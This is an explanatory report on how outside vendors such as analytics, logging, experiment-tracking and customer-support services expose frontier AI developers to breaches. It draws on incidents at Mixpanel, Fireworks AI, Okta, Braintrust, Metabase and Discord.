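# Third-party telemetry and SaaS vendors as an attack surface for frontier AI developers

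## The outside suppliers of an AI developer and the access they hold

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies guard their models closely, but like other technology firms they buy much of what they use from vendors, outside companies that supply services, software or staff. Vendors provide computing power, login pages, software for support, sales and payroll, and people who label data or answer customers. Each vendor widens the developer's attack surface, the set of places where an attacker could get in or take something out, because an attacker who cannot break into the developer may be able to break into a vendor instead. In November 2025, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), an attacker exported names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers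 from the analytics vendor Mixpanel without entering OpenAI's own systems.

Much of the software that developers buy is software as a service (SaaS), which the vendor runs on its own servers and customers use over the internet, usually in a browser. Whatever a customer's staff type into the program therefore ends up on the vendor's machines. Telemetry is data that a product or system sends automatically about its use, errors or performance. When someone opens a web page, a script may report the page, browser, rough location and account number to an analytics vendor. When a program crashes, it may send a logging vendor a record of what it was doing. Nobody reviews each message before it is sent, so telemetry can include data that nobody meant to send.

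Developers accept this access because a good login system or support desk takes specialists, and most developers would rather have their engineers work on models. Outside computing power is even harder to do without. OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft was responsible for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Writing software in-house does not remove the risk either. In July 2024, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that OpenAI's own ChatGPT app for the Mac stored conversations in plain text, where an intruder on the computer could read them (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then began encrypting them. A vendor that does one job for thousands of customers may well do it more safely than the developer would, but it also adds a place outside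 the developer's control from which its data can leak.

### Four kinds of access

An attacker's gain from compromising a vendor depends on what the vendor has. Some vendors hold a copy of the developer's data. Some hold credentials (passwords, keys, tokens, certificates or other proof of access rights) for the developer's systems. Some supply code that runs inside the developer's products or its build pipeline, the automated steps that fetch packages, compile, test, sign and publish software. Some supply staff who use the developer's systems to do their work. A single vendor can easily have two or three of these.

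The break-ins at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, involved both data and credentials. Fireworks found unauthorized use of its internal credentials on October 6, 2026, and three of its customers have since traced their own incidents to it. At Notion, which makes workplace software, the attackers needed only the data that Fireworks held. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that they accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that nobody could link most of the transcripts to a particular customer.

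Uber and the coding tool Cursor had given Fireworks credentials as well, and there the attackers got further. According to the companies' accounts in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts never fired. Cursor says that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records left by AI coding agents. Those records contained further credentials that nobody had redacted, and these led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace. A vendor's reach is everything an attacker can get to after compromising it, including through such further steps, and it can be much larger than the vendor's contract suggests.

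An attacker can also reach a developer by tampering with outside code, without taking anything from the vendor. The tampered code arrives with the next update and runs with whatever permissions the developer gives it. OpenAI had two such incidents in the first half of 2026, both involving widely used free software packages. After the attack on the package axios, OpenAI revoked the certificate it used to sign its Mac apps. After the attack on a family of packages named TanStack, OpenAI said that its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android were affected and that it would re-sign all its apps. A signing key lets a computer check that an app comes from the company named on it, so a thief could use one to pass off malicious software as OpenAI's. OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone did so in either case.

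If a vendor's employees can open customer accounts or review flagged conversations, an attacker can try to gain that access by deceiving or bribing an employee, or by taking over an employee's computer. That computer is often part of a vendor environment, meaning the machines or accounts that the vendor runs and its staff use to reach the developer's systems. The developer may have strict rules for its own laptops but no direct control over the vendor's machines and accounts.

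### Keys, tokens and shared servers

API keys are among the credentials that recur in incident reports. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service to identify which account to use and bill. Programs cannot answer a prompt on a phone, so a key usually works without a second check. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers harvesting access tokens for AI services for LLM-jacking, which means running AI models on somebody else's account.

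A session token keeps a person logged in to a website. After the user enters a password and passes any second check, the website gives the browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request. Anyone who copies the token can often act as that user until it expires, without logging in. Two-step login does little to prevent this, since the user has already completed both steps.

An OAuth token lets one application act in another on a user's or company's behalf, without the password. When a scheduling app asks to see your calendar and you click "allow", the calendar service issues the app a token, which the app keeps using, often for months. The token carries a list of permissions, and people tend to approve whatever the app requests. In a company, an administrator may approve a sales or support tool for the whole organisation at once, and the tool's vendor then stores a token that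 gives access to the records of every department using it.

Anyone who holds one of these credentials can use it. A service that receives a valid key or token cannot directly tell whether the vendor or a thief sent it, which may be why Uber's alerts did not go off. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting what a key opens, which network addresses can use it and how long it lasts, but someone has to set those limits for each key, and the defaults are often permissive.

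Vendors also hold these credentials in large numbers. Most SaaS is multi-tenant, meaning that one installation of the vendor's software stores many customers' data and keeps it separate by checking which customer is making each request. This arrangement is inexpensive, and a security fix reaches every customer on the same day. But the check applies only to customers. An attacker who takes over a vendor employee's account or obtains the vendor's internal credentials may bypass it and be able to read many customers' data, including any tokens stored there.

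Vendors appeal to attackers because a single vendor can serve thousands of customers. Mixpanel says it serves more than 11,000 corporate customers, according to Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*. Fireworks has more than 10,000, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. An attacker who fools one employee at such a company may be able to reach thousands of its customers, some of them far better defended than the vendor, though a break-in need not expose them all. Fireworks said the intrusion it found on October 6 affected a "limited number of customer accounts", without specifying how many in that phrase.

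### What the published lists show

The closest thing to a public count of a developer's vendors is its list of subprocessors, the vendors that help it handle personal data it processes for customers. OpenAI (2025) named 12 outside companies in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) names those 12 and seven more in the list it updated on July 9, 2026. Five of the seven new vendors supply cloud infrastructure, for which the earlier list named only Microsoft. Some existing vendors have also taken on more work. Accenture, for example, provided customer support in 2025 and now also moderates content. Anthropic also publishes a list and says it uses multiple cloud providers to process customer data.

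The table below groups the 19 vendors by type and adds three types not found among them. OpenAI lists each vendor's purpose but not its permissions, so the last four columns are based on how such services normally work, not on any contract.

| Type of vendor | On OpenAI's list, July 2026 | Copy of data | Credentials | Code | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 6, e.g. Microsoft, CoreWeave, Cerebras | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
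| Customer support | 5, e.g. Salesforce, Intercom, TaskUs | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Where the vendor supplies people |
| Storing and moving data | 3: Snowflake, Fivetran, Confluent | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Login and user accounts | 2: Okta, WorkOS | Account details | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Content moderation platform | 1: Cinder | Flagged samples | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Links to customers' other software | 1: Merge | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
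| Content delivery and web hosting | 1: Cloudflare | Data in transit | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Product analytics | None | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Software packages | None | No | No | Yes | No |
| Data labelling and model testing | None | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |

Cloud infrastructure fits the scheme least well because the developer's code runs on the vendor's machines, rather than the reverse. Whoever controls a machine may control much of what runs on it.

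Some vendors on the list have less access to a given customer's data than their listing suggests. WorkOS and Merge are involved only if the customer chooses to use them, and Pylon Labs, a support vendor, only for premium support. Moderators see only samples of content that OpenAI's models have flagged. If an API customer has zero data retention, meaning OpenAI does not keep what the customer sends, none of that data goes to Snowflake, Confluent or Cinder. A breach at a listed vendor also does not show that anyone reached the developer's customers through it. For example, WorkOS disclosed a hack in the autumn of 2026, but that alone does not establish whether OpenAI's data was affected.

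OpenAI's subprocessor list leaves out much of the company's exposure, however. It covers what OpenAI calls Customer Data, which comes from its API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT, and it covers individual subscribers only for websites they build with ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate list of four outside companies for its advertising tools. Mixpanel was not on the April 2025 list, seven months before its breach exposed OpenAI's users, probably because the account details it collected did not count as Customer Data. Other developers define their lists differently. World Labs' *Subprocessors* (2025), from a smaller AI company, includes the analytics vendor Posthog, whose services include tracking users' behaviour and recording their sessions.

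Subprocessor lists can omit individual contractors who have access to customer data. SpaceXSI (2026), the company formerly named xAI, excludes its "employees, contractors, or consultants" from the definition of subprocessor in its data processing terms, so such a contractor would not appear. The lists also omit makers of software packages, which process no data for anyone, and internal tools that handle no customer data, including the services where staff chat, write documents, store code, track experiments and run payroll. A developer may use dozens of these tools, and they matter more than the support desk to an attacker seeking research.

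A developer's outside suppliers also include its vendors' own vendors. Greig reports that the second Fireworks intrusion, on October 24, came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and that the attackers took datasets and billing records. A Fireworks customer could have vetted Fireworks thoroughly without ever hearing of that provider.

### What there is to protect

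More vendors have access to user data than to any other asset. This data ranges from names and email addresses to whole conversations, where people paste contracts, source code and details about their health. A leak mostly harms the users, who did not choose the vendor and may not have known about it.

Internal research means the developer's training methods, experimental results, unreleased code and plans. A rival or a foreign government could use it to skip years of failed experiments. In July 2024 Fortune, drawing on The New York Times, reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technologies. OpenAI had told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but had not told the public. Companies commonly rent their messaging systems, so much of their research discussion is stored on vendors' servers. Subprocessor lists leave out this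 sort of tool.

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer monitoring their use or being able to close their account. A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen key within minutes. Few vendors have access to the weights. Cloud companies are the main exception, because a developer that runs a model on rented machines has to put the weights there. An analytics or support vendor has no reason to hold them, so an attacker who started from one would have to find a credential there that led into the developer's systems, then get from those systems to the weights.

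## Analytics, logging and experiment-tracking services

Analytics vendors record what visitors do on a developer's website, logging vendors record what its servers do, and experiment trackers record what happens while its researchers train a model. A single record usually looks harmless, but a vendor may keep millions of them for years. In 2025, a breach of Mixpanel, an analytics vendor, exposed the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers.

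### From a click to an export

For example, a programmer at an insurance company might log in to an AI developer's website to manage the company's API account. The API is the interface through which customers' programs send requests to the developer's models. The account page makes the programmer's browser load a script from the analytics vendor. The browser gives this script the same privileges as the developer's own code, so it can read what the page displays and what the programmer types into it. Most tracking scripts use only a few of these privileges.

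Because Dana has logged in, the developer's code can also give the script her user ID, organisation ID, name and email address. The vendor doesn't need a name or email address to count clicks, but product teams often include them because they make it easy to look up a customer and see where she got stuck.

When Dana clicks the button that creates a new API key, the script sends the vendor an event, a short message with the name of the action, the time, her IDs, the address of the page, the site she came from, and her browser and operating system. The vendor's server also receives the internet address the message came from, as any web server does, and can use it to estimate her city. It then adds a row to its database, all without Dana seeing it.

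A product manager at the developer opens the vendor's website to find out how many people who viewed the key page went on to create a key. For larger studies, staff download the rows in bulk, or a program does so every night with a stored credential, producing a file with one line per event or user. Because exporting is an ordinary function of the product, an attacker who takes over the right account can export data without breaking into the database.

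For *A data breach at analytics giant Mixpanel leaves a lot of open questions*, TechCrunch reporters examined the traffic leaving several apps that contain Mixpanel's code, including Imgur and Park Mobile. The apps sent Mixpanel varying amounts of detail, including taps and logins, device type, screen size, mobile carrier, user ID and the exact time. The table below compares the usual fields with those that OpenAI listed as possibly exposed in 2025.

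| Field | Where it comes from | On OpenAI's list of exposed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Name and email address | The developer's account records | Yes |
| User or organisation ID | The developer's account records | Yes |
| City, state and country | An estimate, usually from the internet address | Yes |
| Browser and operating system | The browser | Yes |
| Referring website | The browser, which reports where the visitor came from | Yes |
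| Address of the page viewed | The browser | No |
| Action taken and exact time | The script | No |
| Screen size, network type, mobile carrier | The device, mostly in phone apps | No |

OpenAI described the exposed data as "user profile information", which suggests one row per person rather than one per click. That would explain why its list of exposed data omits page addresses and times, though OpenAI has not published a sample of the data.

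Analytics companies often say their data is pseudonymous, meaning that a random-looking ID replaces each person's name. TechCrunch points out that others can often still identify people, for example by matching device details across several apps. In OpenAI's case, the data included names, so identifying people would not have required any matching.

### What the scripts pick up by accident

When someone searches a website, the search terms often appear in the page address. The address can also contain the number of a private document, or the one-time code in a link that resets a password or accepts an invitation. A tracking script that records every address records these too, unless the developer has set it to remove them. The referring address reveals less than it used to, because most browsers now trim it to the site's name when a visitor moves from one site to another. Even the name can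 be informative if it belongs to a company's internal tool.

Session recordings capture the contents of a page and every later change, scroll and mouse movement, so that the developer's staff can replay a visit and see where the user got confused. On a chatbot site, this includes the user's conversation unless the developer has marked that part of the page to be hidden, which must be done again whenever the page changes. Mixpanel offers session recordings and has acknowledged that they sometimes include sensitive information it should not have collected, according to TechCrunch.

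Mistakes also happen in the vendor's own code. In 2018 Mixpanel admitted that its script had been collecting users' passwords by accident.

### How attackers took OpenAI's data from Mixpanel

Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* gives November 8, 2025 as the day the company detected a "smishing" (text-message phishing) campaign. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the hackers used such a message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems and from there to customer data. Mixpanel has not published what the messages said or how many employees fell for them. TechCrunch sent Mixpanel's chief executive, Jen Taylor, more than a dozen questions, including whether staff accounts had multi-factor authentication, and got no reply.

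After the intrusion, Mixpanel ended all active sessions, replaced compromised credentials, reset every employee's password and reviewed its login, session and export logs for the affected accounts. These steps are consistent with an attacker using one or more real accounts to download data through normal functions, though Mixpanel has not confirmed this.

OpenAI gives a slightly different date, saying that Mixpanel learned on November 9 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Both dates may be right if Mixpanel noticed the messages one day and the export the next. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on November 25 gave it a copy of the affected data. For those 16 days, OpenAI apparently lacked the data it needed to work out which users to warn.

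OpenAI published its account of the Mixpanel breach on November 26, the day before Thanksgiving. TechCrunch dates Mixpanel's own post to the same day, while SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* dates it to Thanksgiving. Mixpanel's post did not say that anyone had taken customer data, so the public learned this from OpenAI, a Mixpanel customer.

OpenAI said that the exposed fields were limited to those marked in the table above, and that the data contained no chats, API requests, API usage records, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs. It also said that session tokens were unaffected. An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, told TechCrunch that the data did not include phones' advertising identifiers, which might have let someone link a person's OpenAI account to their activity in other apps. OpenAI could check these claims against its copy of the data,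 but that copy came from Mixpanel, so the assurance depends on Mixpanel having correctly identified what the attacker took.

Nobody has published the number of people affected by the Mixpanel breach. Mixpanel says that it affected a limited number of customers. One was the cryptocurrency tax service CoinTracker, according to *Mixpanel discloses new breach via third-party software flaw* (Reyes, 2026). TechCrunch put Mixpanel's total number of customers at 8,000 and SiliconANGLE put it at more than 29,000, both citing the company's website. The gap probably comes from different ways of counting.

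OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its products and stopped using the vendor. It also said it was reviewing its vendors' security more widely and raising its requirements for them. It did not advise users to change their passwords or replace their API keys, since the attacker had neither.

On December 19, OpenAI corrected its description of who had been affected. The original post mentioned only API users, and TechCrunch had reported that the incident did not directly affect ChatGPT users. The new version added "a limited number of ChatGPT users" who had submitted a help centre ticket or been logged in to the API website. OpenAI says it had notified these people at the same time as everyone else and had changed only the wording. Someone who had only asked OpenAI for help with ChatGPT could therefore have a record at an analytics company, and OpenAI's public account omitted such people for three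 weeks.

### What one row or many rows give away

Suppose the thief has the row for Dana Ruiz, which contains her name, work email address, city, browser and operating system (Chrome on Windows), and her organisation's account ID. The thief cannot log in with these details but could use them for phishing. Most people can spot a crude phishing email because it gets something wrong or is vague about who they are. A message to Dana could use her name, refer to a login from her city and browser, and quote the organisation ID shown on her account page. She might well conclude that only the developer could have sent it.

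The message would then ask Dana for something the row lacks, such as a password or an API key. OpenAI warned its users about such messages, told them to check that messages came from an official OpenAI address and recommended multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication helps if Dana types her password into a false login page, though an attacker may try to trick her into giving up the code as well, and it doesn't help if she pastes an API key into a reply.

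A thief could learn about companies by sorting the rows by organisation ID. To continue the invented example, 14 rows might share an ID, with eleven email addresses belonging to a regional bank and three to a consulting firm. The thief would then know that the bank has a team building on the developer's API, that consultants are helping, roughly where they all work and what their names are. The bank may not have told its own customers any of this. The email addresses in the whole file would amount to a partial customer list, which a rival's sales team would want and a more serious attacker could use to choose targets.

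A thief could learn only a limited amount from the OpenAI data in this way. Without usage records, they cannot tell a company that sends millions of requests a day from one whose engineer signed up once out of curiosity. OpenAI has not said how complete the stolen file was, so it may also omit many organisations.

### Records that outlast the contract

Ending a contract stops new data from flowing to the vendor but does not by itself remove the data the vendor already has. A disputed case from December 2025 illustrates the risk. On December 12, the adult video site Pornhub said that an incident at an analytics provider had affected some of its paying users. ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion, was threatening to leak or sell the data unless Pornhub paid, according to SiliconANGLE's *ShinyHunters claims theft of Pornhub Premium user data in extortion attempt* (2025). The group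 claimed to have 94 gigabytes of data, containing 201,211,943 records, from the Mixpanel breach.

Mixpanel said it did not believe the exposed Pornhub Premium user data came from a security incident at Mixpanel. Its statement, quoted in TechNadu's *Pornhub Premium User Data Exposed Allegedly Due to Third-Party Mixpanel Breach*, said that a legitimate employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed the data in 2023. Particle News' *pornhub ties reported user data exposure to former analytics vendor* reports Pornhub's position that the records date from its use of Mixpanel and that it stopped using Mixpanel in 2021.

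It is unclear how the group got the data. But if both companies' dates are right, the records were still available at Mixpanel about two years after Pornhub stopped using it. The attackers said the records included email addresses, searches, video URLs and the times the videos were watched. Product teams routinely collect such data, but here it showed what named people had watched. OpenAI's post about its own breach does not say whether Mixpanel deleted OpenAI's older data when the two companies stopped working together.

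Mixpanel disclosed a second breach on December 4, 2026, a year after OpenAI had stopped using its services. The first breach relied on deception, but this time the attackers exploited a flaw in open-source software that Mixpanel used in its web application. KBY Technologies' *Mixpanel Breach* gives the company's timeline, in which attackers began using the flaw on November 26, and Mixpanel noticed suspicious activity on November 30 and found the cause on December 1. Mixpanel has not named the faulty software or said how many customers were affected or what data the attackers could see.

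Mixpanel's countermeasures covered several routes to this kind of data. The company logged out all users, replaced its internal credentials, and cut off outside applications that customers had connected through OAuth. It also stopped accepting project API secrets for exports and queries. A project secret is a single string that any script could use to download a project's data, and many customers probably had one in an old script. Customers must now use service accounts, which are separate identities for programs. A company can usually give each account its own permissions and shut it down without affecting the others.

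### Error reports and server logs

Developers also collect telemetry from their own machines, for example through error trackers, services that receive a report whenever a program fails. The report typically lists the functions that were running at the time and may include the data they were handling. Engineers want that data because it often explains the failure, but it might be a user's prompt in an AI product, or a password or key in a program that connects to other services.

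Log collectors continuously record activity on every server, including which program called which, when, from which machine and on whose behalf. A year of logs can serve as a fairly good map of a company's internal systems. Vendors offer filters that delete anything resembling a credit card number or an API key before storing the logs. These filters generally look for known patterns, so they can miss an unusual credential. The agent logs that led attackers from Fireworks AI to Cursor, for instance, still contained credentials.

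Agents make this problem larger. An ordinary program logs what its author decided to log, but a coding agent's log can include every file the agent opened and every command it ran, along with the results, any of which may contain a secret. Warp, which makes a command-line program with built-in AI agents, disclosed a breach on October 23, 2026 that exposed agent logs and user telemetry. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) count Warp among at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and add three more from early November.

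Some logging services have to hold their customers' credentials to work. Braintrust tests its customers' AI products and records how they perform. To test a product that uses an outside model, it has to call that model, so customers give it their API keys. In May 2026, SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reported that hackers had entered one of Braintrust's Amazon Web Services accounts and may have obtained these keys. Braintrust learned of the intrusion on May 4, after someone reported suspicious behaviour. It locked the account and replaced its internal credentials, according to Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*.

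Braintrust emailed its customers the next day and urged them to replace their keys. Speed matters more here than in a case like Mixpanel's, because a thief can use a stolen key immediately and run up a large bill within hours. Replacing the key also fixes the problem completely, while customers have no such fix for a leaked name and email address.

In May 2026 attackers also used a leaked GitHub token to read the source code of Grafana, whose software turns logs and measurements into charts, and then tried to extort money from the company. ThaiCERT's *Grafana Discloses Security Breach After Attackers Used Leaked GitHub Token* notes that Grafana had not disclosed which parts of the code the attackers saw or for how long. Stealing a vendor's code is much less serious for its customers than stealing their logs, but it could help an attacker find flaws in software that many of them run.

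### Reporting tools with a database login

Customers send their data to vendors such as Mixpanel and Braintrust, whereas reporting tools such as Metabase fetch it from the customer's database. The company gives the tool a database login, and the tool runs a query whenever someone opens a chart. Heaton (2026), in *The dashboard tool with your database password*, argues that a half-forgotten dashboard is one of the most valuable systems a business has, because its login gives access to the live database.

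On August 6, 2026, Metabase disclosed that attackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw in its hosted service. Someone without an account could gain administrator control by sending the tool a specially written request. The attacker could then steal the saved database logins and read and export any data those logins gave access to. Metabase rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

One customer, the software-testing company Cypress, says an attacker exploited the flaw on July 31 and was able to query some data in its Metabase account. Metabase notified Cypress on August 6 and supplied logs of the activity. The laptop maker Framework told its customers that attackers had accessed its Metabase system on August 3 and taken names, email addresses and the IP addresses people had logged in from.

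Copies of Metabase that customers ran on their own servers had the same flaw. These customers had avoided storing their data with a vendor, but they still ran the vendor's code and had to install the fix themselves. A developer's exposure through a tool like this depends mostly on the database login it gives the tool. If that login can read only a table of monthly totals, an attacker who steals it can read only those totals.

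### Feature flags

A feature flag is a switch in a program that lets a company turn a feature on for some people without releasing a new version. A developer might test a new voice mode on its own staff, then on 1% of subscribers, then on everyone. Vendors of flag services store the switches and the rules for which users get each feature. OpenAI agreed to buy one of these vendors, Statsig, in September 2025.

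When a product runs in a browser, the developer's server can decide which features a visitor gets and send only those. Often, though, the browser receives a list of flags with their values, and code in the page uses it to decide what to display. Anyone can read this list with the inspection tools built into every major browser, and it may include features that are switched off for that visitor. A developer that used a flag name such as the hypothetical "video_agent_launch_test" would reveal part of its plans without a breach.

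Some services scramble the names of unreleased features before sending them. This helps, but the page's code may still contain the features' buttons and explanatory text in readable form. A developer that wants to keep a feature secret has to keep all of it on the server until launch.

A feature-flag vendor's database holds more than any visitor can see. For example, a rule that turns a feature on for everyone with a certain company's email address also reveals that the company is testing the feature. An attacker who could edit the rules might do more harm than one who could only read them, since flags control how the product behaves. How much more would depend on what the flags controlled, which could be anything from the colour of a button to a check on dangerous requests.

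### What a training run leaves behind

In a training run, a program repeatedly gives a model data, measures how badly the model predicts that data and adjusts its weights. Before a large run, researchers usually do many small ones to compare designs. An experiment tracker receives measurements from each run as it proceeds and displays them side by side. Well-known trackers include Weights & Biases and Neptune, which OpenAI agreed to buy in December 2025.

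The main measurement is the loss. For a language model this is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If the loss is 2.0, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about *e*⁻², or 13.5%. Researchers plot the loss over the run as a curve, which normally drops steeply at first and then flattens. The curve shows them whether a design is learning faster than the previous one, or whether something has gone wrong.

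The tracker also stores hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before a run, such as the size of the model and how strongly each step adjusts the weights. A few of these can be combined to calculate figures that frontier developers often keep secret. Suppose a record lists 500,000 steps, each on 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Multiplying these gives about 16.8 trillion tokens of training data. If the model has 200 billion parameters (its weights), a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token puts the whole run at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

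Researchers write some of the most informative parts of experiment logs themselves. To tell hundreds of runs apart, they name them after the idea being tested, and may add a note on how it went. A series of 40 runs that differ in one setting shows which values the team tried and, from the loss curves, which worked best. Weights & Biases normally also records the command that started the run, the machine's name and the code version. A rival could learn from these records which ideas had failed, something that published papers seldom report.

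Experiment trackers can store files as well as measurements. These files may include checkpoints, the copies of a model that a training program saves at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. Checkpoints contain the model's weights, so a developer that saved them with an outside tracker would share its most closely guarded asset with the vendor. Frontier developers rarely publish how they set up these tools.

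Training machines also need an outbound connection to reach an outside tracker. A developer that wants to keep those machines off the internet must either make an exception for the tracker's traffic or run its own tracker. Many organisations run their own with MLflow, which is free and open-source.

Running the tracker in-house keeps the records away from a vendor, but the software can still have flaws. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that hackers were exploiting a flaw in MLflow in August 2026 to steal credentials. The flaw let outsiders make an MLflow server send requests to addresses inside its owner's network that they could not reach directly. On rented cloud machines, one of these addresses commonly supplies temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. The credentials would give a thief whatever permissions the owner had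 given the tracker, which often include access to the storage where it keeps its files and any checkpoints saved there.

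## Customer support platforms and outsourced support staff

Unlike analytics scripts and logs, which collect data automatically, a support system collects what people type and attach when something has gone wrong, and they often send more than the problem requires. Developers usually rent the support software from one vendor and may hire support staff through another, so a complaint about a bill can pass through several outside companies.

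### What people put in a ticket

A ticket records one request for help, with all its messages and attachments. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* lists what users should include, such as their account's email address, the time of the problem, their browser, whether they are on a home or corporate network, and any screenshots, screen recordings or code that illustrate the problem. OpenAI tells users to leave out passwords and sensitive data, but a screenshot of a failed chat still includes the conversation, and code that calls an API often contains the key. Users appealing a ban may describe the flagged conversation at length, and support staff add their own notes about the customer.

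OpenAI's staff may ask a user who reports a fault in the website for a HAR file, a recording of what the browser and the website send each other while the user repeats the problem. The browser normally sends the user's session token with each request, so an unfiltered HAR file can give anyone who opens it access to the account. OpenAI warns that these files can contain sensitive data and suggests a free Cloudflare tool for cleaning them. Some browsers, including Chrome, clean them automatically. If a file is larger than 25 megabytes, OpenAI asks the user to put it in cloud storage and send a link, which leaves another copy there until the user deletes it.

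### From the chat window to a contractor's screen

Suppose Dana Ruiz, the invented programmer from the analytics example, finds that her company's API requests have started failing. She opens the chat window on the developer's help site, where a bot answers first, and pastes in the failing code with the API key still in it. The bot can't solve the problem, so the software queues her ticket for a person.

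An employee of an outsourcing firm opens the ticket in a browser. Beside Dana's message, the employee typically sees her name, plan and recent payments, which the support software fetches from the developer's systems with a stored credential. If the employee can't help either, one of the developer's engineers takes over and may copy the code into a bug tracker. If that happens, Dana's key is in at least two systems, and she can't delete it from either, though she can still cancel it.

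OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) lists TaskUs as providing support from the Philippines, and Accenture from the Philippines, the United States and Canada. OpenAI says these vendors process business customers' data only when the customer chooses to share it in a support case. Anthropic uses the support software company Intercom, along with Nutun in South Africa and Boldr in Canada, according to a July 2026 copy of its vendor list captured by ConductAtlas (2026). Intercom's own *Subprocessors List* includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for AI processing, so one AI developer's support messages could be processed by a rival's models.

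### How attackers used Okta's support system

In 2023 attackers stole session tokens from the support system of Okta, which runs login services for other businesses. They did not reach the separate support system for Auth0, an Okta login service that OpenAI now uses.

Most of this account comes from *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* by Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023). An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the password of a service account that could view and update support cases was saved in that Google account. Okta thinks the attacker most likely got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device. The service account had no two-factor login, which is usual for accounts used by programs. The journalist Dan Goodin, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), argued that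 Okta should at least have limited the network addresses from which the account could connect.

The attacker had access from September 28 to October 17 and obtained files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some were HAR files, and the attacker used the tokens in them to take over login sessions at five customers.

Customers noticed the breach before Okta did. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 1Password was assured that Okta had not been breached and began investigating its own employee who had uploaded the HAR file. The security company BeyondTrust reported separately on October 2 and insisted that Okta was the source.

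For 14 days, Okta's investigators checked only the events that its support software logged when someone opened a file from within a case. The attacker had gone straight to the list of files, and the software logged that as a different type of event. On October 13 BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address it had linked to the attacker, and Okta searched for it and found the service account three days later. Okta disabled the account on October 17 and revoked the tokens in the files it knew the attacker had taken. Some of the logs had arrived late, and on October 19 it found more downloads and revoked more tokens. Cloudflare, the fifth target, had meanwhile traced an attack on its systems to a ticket that one of its employees had recently opened with Okta.

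Okta disclosed the breach on October 20. It told customers in Bradbury (2023), *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, that if it had not contacted them, there was no impact on their Okta environment or support tickets. On November 29 it revised the scope, saying the attacker had also downloaded a report containing the names and email addresses of all users of the affected support system. For about 97% of them, that was the only contact information exposed. Many were administrators, who control logins at their companies, and Okta warned them to expect phishing. KrebsOnSecurity noted that 6% of Okta's customers still let administrators log in without a second factor.

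### Discord's identity documents

Besides tokens like those Okta's attacker wanted, a support system can also hold documents that nobody can cancel. The chat platform Discord estimates users' ages, and users who disputed the estimate could appeal by sending a photo of a government ID. On October 3, 2025, Discord announced that someone had accessed its support data through an outside supplier. On October 9, it named the supplier as 5CA, an outsourcing company, in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025).

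Discord and the hackers trying to extort it gave very different figures. The hackers' figures below come from *Discord denies massive breach, confirms limited exposure of 70K ID photos* (Paganini, 2025).

| | Discord | The hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Government IDs | Photos from about 70,000 users | More than 2.1 million images in one claim, over 70,000 IDs in another |
| People affected | A "limited number" who had contacted support | 5.5 million |
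| Tickets taken | No figure | 8.4 million, of which 521,000 concerned age checks |
| Access beyond support | None | Millions of queries to Discord's internal systems |

The gap is too large to result from Discord counting users while the hackers count images, since that would require 30 images per user. The hackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and one of their own claims is close to Discord's number. Discord also had a reason to keep its estimate low, and no outside investigator has published a count. Discord said the hackers' numbers were wrong and refused to pay the hackers, who had first asked for $5 million and later $3.5 million.

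The companies also disagreed about who had been breached. Discord said the breach was at 5CA, not at Discord. In a statement Cyber Daily dates to October 14, 5CA replied that none of its systems were involved and that it had never handled government IDs for Discord. It suggested that "human error" might be to blame, according to SecurityWeek's *Customer Service Firm 5CA Denies Responsibility for Discord Data Breach*. Zendesk, whose support software the hackers said they had accessed, told SecurityWeek that nobody had compromised its systems or exploited a flaw in its products.

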